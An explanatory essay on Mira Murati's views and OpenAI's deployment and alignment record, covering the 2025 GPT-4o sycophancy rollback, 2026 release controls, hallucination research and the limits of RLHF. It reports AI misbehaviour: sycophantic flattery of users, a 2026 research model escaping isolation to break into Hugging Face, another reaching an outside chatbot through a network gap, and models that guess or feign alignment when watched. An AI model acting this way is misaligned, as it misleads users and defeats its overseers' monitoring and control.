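One objection to iterative deployment is that it uses the public as test subjects. OpenAI's customers chose to use GPT-3, but the people who received spam written with it did not, and they gained nothing from what OpenAI learned. In the 2022 post, OpenAI conceded that what is good for a user can be bad for society. Its example was automated copywriting, which helps the people who produce content but may make public information worse.

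At Dartmouth College in June 2024, Murati replied that developers carry much of the responsibility for how AI is used, but share it with governments, the media and the rest of society. She said people need access to the technology to do their part. This is a reasonable case against developing AI in secret, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company still decides when to release a model and how much risk is acceptable, and the people affected usually cannot refuse. Murati has also acknowledged that people left OpenAI over its deployment strategy. In 2023 she told the Associated Press that the company's thinking about the safest way to deploy was probably what had changed most since she joined.

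### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, seven months after Murati left, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably pushed the model toward agreement. OpenAI believed that the changes together had also weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Like the reward models in the overoptimization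 experiments, the buttons were an imperfect measure of what people want, and they carried the same danger.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call."

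The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Murati's argument holds up in one respect, because within three days wide use exposed a problem OpenAI had not foreseen, and the company could undo the release. But the small trial, which is supposed to catch such faults before they reach everyone, made the update look better. People who enjoy flattery give it good ratings, so collecting more of the same ratings would not have helped. OpenAI needed to decide beforehand that flattery was a fault and then measure it. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a launch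 even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgment.

### Release reviews in 2026

Murati told WIRED in 2023 that OpenAI would have to deploy its models differently as it got closer to artificial general intelligence, which she defined for a16z as a system that can do most intellectual work on its own. OpenAI has since changed its deployment process considerably, mainly by adding controls before release.

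OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, as the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes in detail. During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order. Employees then use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI considers this a large increase in risk, so it tests the model's alignment before this stage, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work, and monitors everything the model does during it. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the warnings from that period and has outside groups test the most capable models. A safety committee of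 the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

This is still iterative deployment, with employees as the first group of users. But the extra controls exist because by 2026 a model could do harm in the laboratory before it had any customers. Murati's argument did not cover this risk, because she had treated the laboratory as the safe place, where the worst outcome was a wrong prediction. In July 2026 a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release got around its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another model in training found a gap in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. That same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety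 cases for frontier AI training* accordingly called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

Outside testers have also gained a larger role than ARC had in 2023. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

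### Murati's position since leaving OpenAI

Murati's own company, Thinking Machines Lab, has kept the central idea. When it introduced itself in February 2025, it said that the best safety measures come from combining research with careful real-world testing. It expected red teaming and post-release monitoring to remain useful for more capable systems, and it planned to share code, data and model specifications with outside alignment researchers. In her June 2026 appearance, Murati also stressed keeping people involved.

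## The limits she admitted and how OpenAI's safety researchers saw them

Murati openly acknowledged the most obvious fault in OpenAI's models, telling Greylock in 2022 that GPT-3 would make things up and would not admit when it didn't know an answer. When the interviewer in TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023) remarked that ChatGPT did this very confidently, she called it "a core challenge." Later that year she told a16z that hallucination was an extremely hard problem but that solving it was "achievable."

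In the Stanford CS25 lecture *Language and Human Alignment*, Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, also called hallucination ChatGPT's biggest limitation. How much it matters depends on the use. Fortune (2023) reported that Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, told Sam Altman in June 2023 that hallucinations might still be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe.

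Murati hoped that conversation would help correct mistakes. She told TIME that if an answer looks wrong, the user can ask "Are you sure?" and the model can try again. But this only works if the user already suspects a mistake. She also wanted models to look things up and cite their sources, as OpenAI's WebGPT had done before ChatGPT. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, said on the podcast TalkRL in 2022 that the people rating its answers often knew nothing about the topic, and that citations let them check a claim against its source. He expected citations to be a big part of the solution, but thought a complete fix would be difficult.

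### How training can teach a model to guess

Schulman gave a more detailed explanation in an April 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarized. RLHF usually starts by training a model to imitate answers that people have written. Suppose one example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "sci-fi." The model has already learned this fact from internet text, so the example trains it to state information it has. Another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo." If the model's earlier training didn't include that title, the correct answer teaches it to guess when it lacks the information.

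Labelers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman wanted some of the examples to show the model expressing uncertainty or challenging a false premise. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do so. He had some reason to think this could work. A base model's next-word predictions are usually well calibrated, he told TalkRL, meaning predictions it rates 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. So the model has information about its own uncertainty, and the problem is getting it to express that in a full answer.

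Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more optimistic. In HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, conducted shortly before GPT-4's release in March 2023, he argued that base models already had the necessary knowledge about the world and were just worse at producing good outputs. He was "quite hopeful" that better RLHF would teach them not to hallucinate, and thought there was a high chance it would solve the problem completely. He said "let's find out" when he raised the question of whether the models would really learn this.

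Schulman saw several obstacles. OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful measure of how much better, so it couldn't teach a model exactly when to hedge. Long answers often mix true and false statements, and a program may have one error in 100 lines. Labelers may also lack the information to check a claim. As a result, RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right," Schulman said.

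### What OpenAI concluded in 2025

Sutskever had doubted that the limitations of early 2023 would still exist two years later. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) described hallucination as still "stubbornly hard to fully solve." The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), traces the problem to both the training of base models and the tests that developers use afterwards.

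A base model would make some false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They imagine a set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Roughly,

$$\text{error rate when writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}$$

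If the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong. This holds when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated.

Birthdays are a good example, because they follow no pattern and there are 364 wrong answers for each person. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

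A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know," but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers compete on these scores and train their models to do well on them.

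Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalizing uncertainty. Santosh Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes one point for a right answer, zero for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error costs $k$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing pays only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

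The model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, or more than 75% sure when the penalty is three.

In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

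The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers, mostly because it declined to answer about half the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. Ordinary users would not see errors this often, since the test is meant to be difficult for models working from memory, and OpenAI notes that some models get nearly every question right. But the table shows that counting only right answers can mislead, because o4-mini would rank higher.

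This evidence gives more support to Murati's claim that the problem can be solved than to Sutskever's hope that better RLHF would be enough. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which RLHF reduced some kinds of hallucination, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But more RLHF will help with the rest only if raters and tests score an honest "I don't know" higher than a confident guess.

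### Answers that labelers cannot check

Murati admitted a second limit to Greylock in 2022. She said that OpenAI had people check its language models' outputs in sensitive uses, and that this would not "scale with more powerful and advanced models." OpenAI would therefore need techniques to help people evaluate the outputs. She was talking about models already in use, but the same difficulty affects training, because RLHF also depends on people's judgments.

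A month earlier Leike, Schulman and their colleague Jeffrey Wu had published OpenAI's alignment plan. They wrote that RLHF had a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes people can accurately evaluate a model's work, and they did not expect the method to be enough for artificial general intelligence. Leike had argued in an essay that March that RLHF "won't scale."

Their example was finding every flaw in a large body of computer code. Suppose a company asks a model for a payment system and gets two versions, each 50,000 lines long. One version lets a customer collect the same refund twice if two requests arrive at the same moment. The other lacks this flaw but is slightly slower. A labeler who follows the instructions carefully tries both for an hour, sees that both work, and picks the faster one. The reward model learns to give higher scores to code like the flawed version, and reinforcement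 learning then makes such code more likely.

RLHF works because judging work is usually easier than doing it. In his Stanford CS25 lecture, Leike pointed out that sports fans can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level, and that researchers find it easier to review a good paper than to write one. Labelers can therefore train a model to write better answers than they could write themselves, but only if they can recognize which answers are better.

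In a 2023 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leike said that RLHF trains a system to avoid the kinds of mistakes people would find. Developers want it to avoid every mistake it knows about, including ones nobody would catch. A system may instead learn to avoid only detectable mistakes, and it would look just as good to its labelers as one that avoided them all.

Leike's solution was scalable oversight, which he defined in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* as techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. In the payment example, a second model could point to the lines that handle refunds and explain how the flaw works. The labeler would then only have to check one suspected bug instead of searching 50,000 lines. People can also train this second model with RLHF, because its suggestions are easier to judge than the whole program.

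OpenAI already had some evidence that this could help. According to its August 2022 plan, people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average when a model wrote critical comments on them. The comments helped even with summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong. But summaries are much shorter than large programs, and OpenAI warned in the plan that an AI assistant's own biases or weaknesses could make the evaluations worse.

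### "Maybe that is all we need"

In her 2023 conversation with a16z, Murati seemed to contradict all this when she said of RLHF, "maybe that is all we need if we push this hard."

She may have meant that RLHF could be enough to align AI in general, which would mean she disagreed with her own alignment team. Just before this remark, she had been explaining how RLHF makes models do what users want. Her interviewer, Martin Casado, responded by asking whether OpenAI had simply been working out, step by step, what it needed to reach artificial general intelligence, and she agreed.

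She may instead have been talking only about hallucination, which she had called an extremely hard problem in the sentence before. Sutskever had expressed the same hope a few months earlier. At the end of the conversation, Murati called superalignment, OpenAI's name for aligning systems much smarter than people, "a difficult technical challenge" and said the company had assembled a team to work on it. A year later she said on the podcast On with Kara Swisher that OpenAI used RLHF to align its current models, and she treated aligning more powerful ones as a separate area of research.

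The narrower reading is more likely, although it doesn't fit perfectly either. Later in the conversation Murati suggested adding web browsing and citations to solve hallucinations, so it seems she didn't think RLHF would be enough even for that. She said "maybe," and was probably thinking aloud. Still, a listener could easily have concluded that OpenAI expected its existing method to solve alignment, when its researchers had written that they didn't expect it to.

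Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already shown that optimizing heavily with RLHF can also make its problems worse. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get.

OpenAI announced its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in July 2023. The company said, in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, that it needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs" to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Sutskever could lead this work and still hope that RLHF would fix hallucinations, because people can often check whether a chatbot has made up a fact.

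Leike told AXRP that the team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher and have it work out how to align its successors, rather than try to align a superintelligent system directly. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that such an AI would need to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI can go wrong, which might already make it dangerous. He asked what problems would be left for it to solve if OpenAI could make it safe.

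Leike replied that researchers have to test models to find out the order in which they gain dangerous and useful abilities. A model could be very helpful with small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing long-term goals of its own. Researchers could also measure how good it was at deceiving people or copying itself out of the company's computers. These are reasonable precautions, but they don't fully answer Filan, and OpenAI had conceded in its 2022 plan that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous.

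### Whether a smarter system is easier to direct

At Dartmouth in June 2024, Murati made a more optimistic argument about powerful AI. She said that safety and capability go hand in hand, and that it is "much easier to direct a smarter system" by telling it what not to do (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*).

This is true of understanding, since a rule against helping with crimes is useless to a model that can't recognize a crime, and a smarter model will cope better with exceptions and unusual cases. But a model can understand a rule without being disposed to follow it. On TalkRL, Schulman made a similar distinction between what a model can do and what it is trying to do, and said that alignment is mostly about the second.

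Labelers preferred even a small version of InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, whose greater size had not made it easier to direct.

It also becomes harder to tell whether training has worked as systems become more capable. Leike asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine one system that truly wants to do what people intend and another that only pretends to while people are watching. Both "look exactly the same when we're looking," he said. He suggested examining the inside of the model and checking whether its answers are consistent across situations. He also wanted researchers to keep their methods for testing alignment separate from their training methods, since a model trained on the test can pass without being aligned.

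### Leike's resignation and Murati's reply

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year project, and the company disbanded the superalignment team. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

Kara Swisher read this to Murati on the podcast On with Kara Swisher that June. Murati praised Leike as a researcher but disagreed that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. She said that his team had been only one of several working on safety, and that many people wrongly think of safety and capability as separate things. She had worked in aerospace and carmaking, and wanted the AI industry to develop the kind of established, practical safety discipline those industries have. She cited OpenAI's record of releasing models as evidence that it took safety seriously.

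She was right about the division of work. Leike himself had told 80,000 Hours that other people at OpenAI would keep current products safe, for example by watching for abuse and stopping users from getting around the safeguards. His team was meant to solve "alignment problems that we don't really have yet." This division also makes OpenAI's record with released models weak evidence against his complaint, because a company can handle the risks of today's chatbots competently and still spend too little on preparing for much more powerful systems.

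Neither Leike's remark nor Murati's reply included figures for staff or computing power that would help settle the disagreement. In 2023 Leike had cited the promised 20% of computing power as proof that OpenAI was serious about superalignment, and noted that the company had made the commitment voluntarily. Murati did not tell Swisher what had happened to that commitment.
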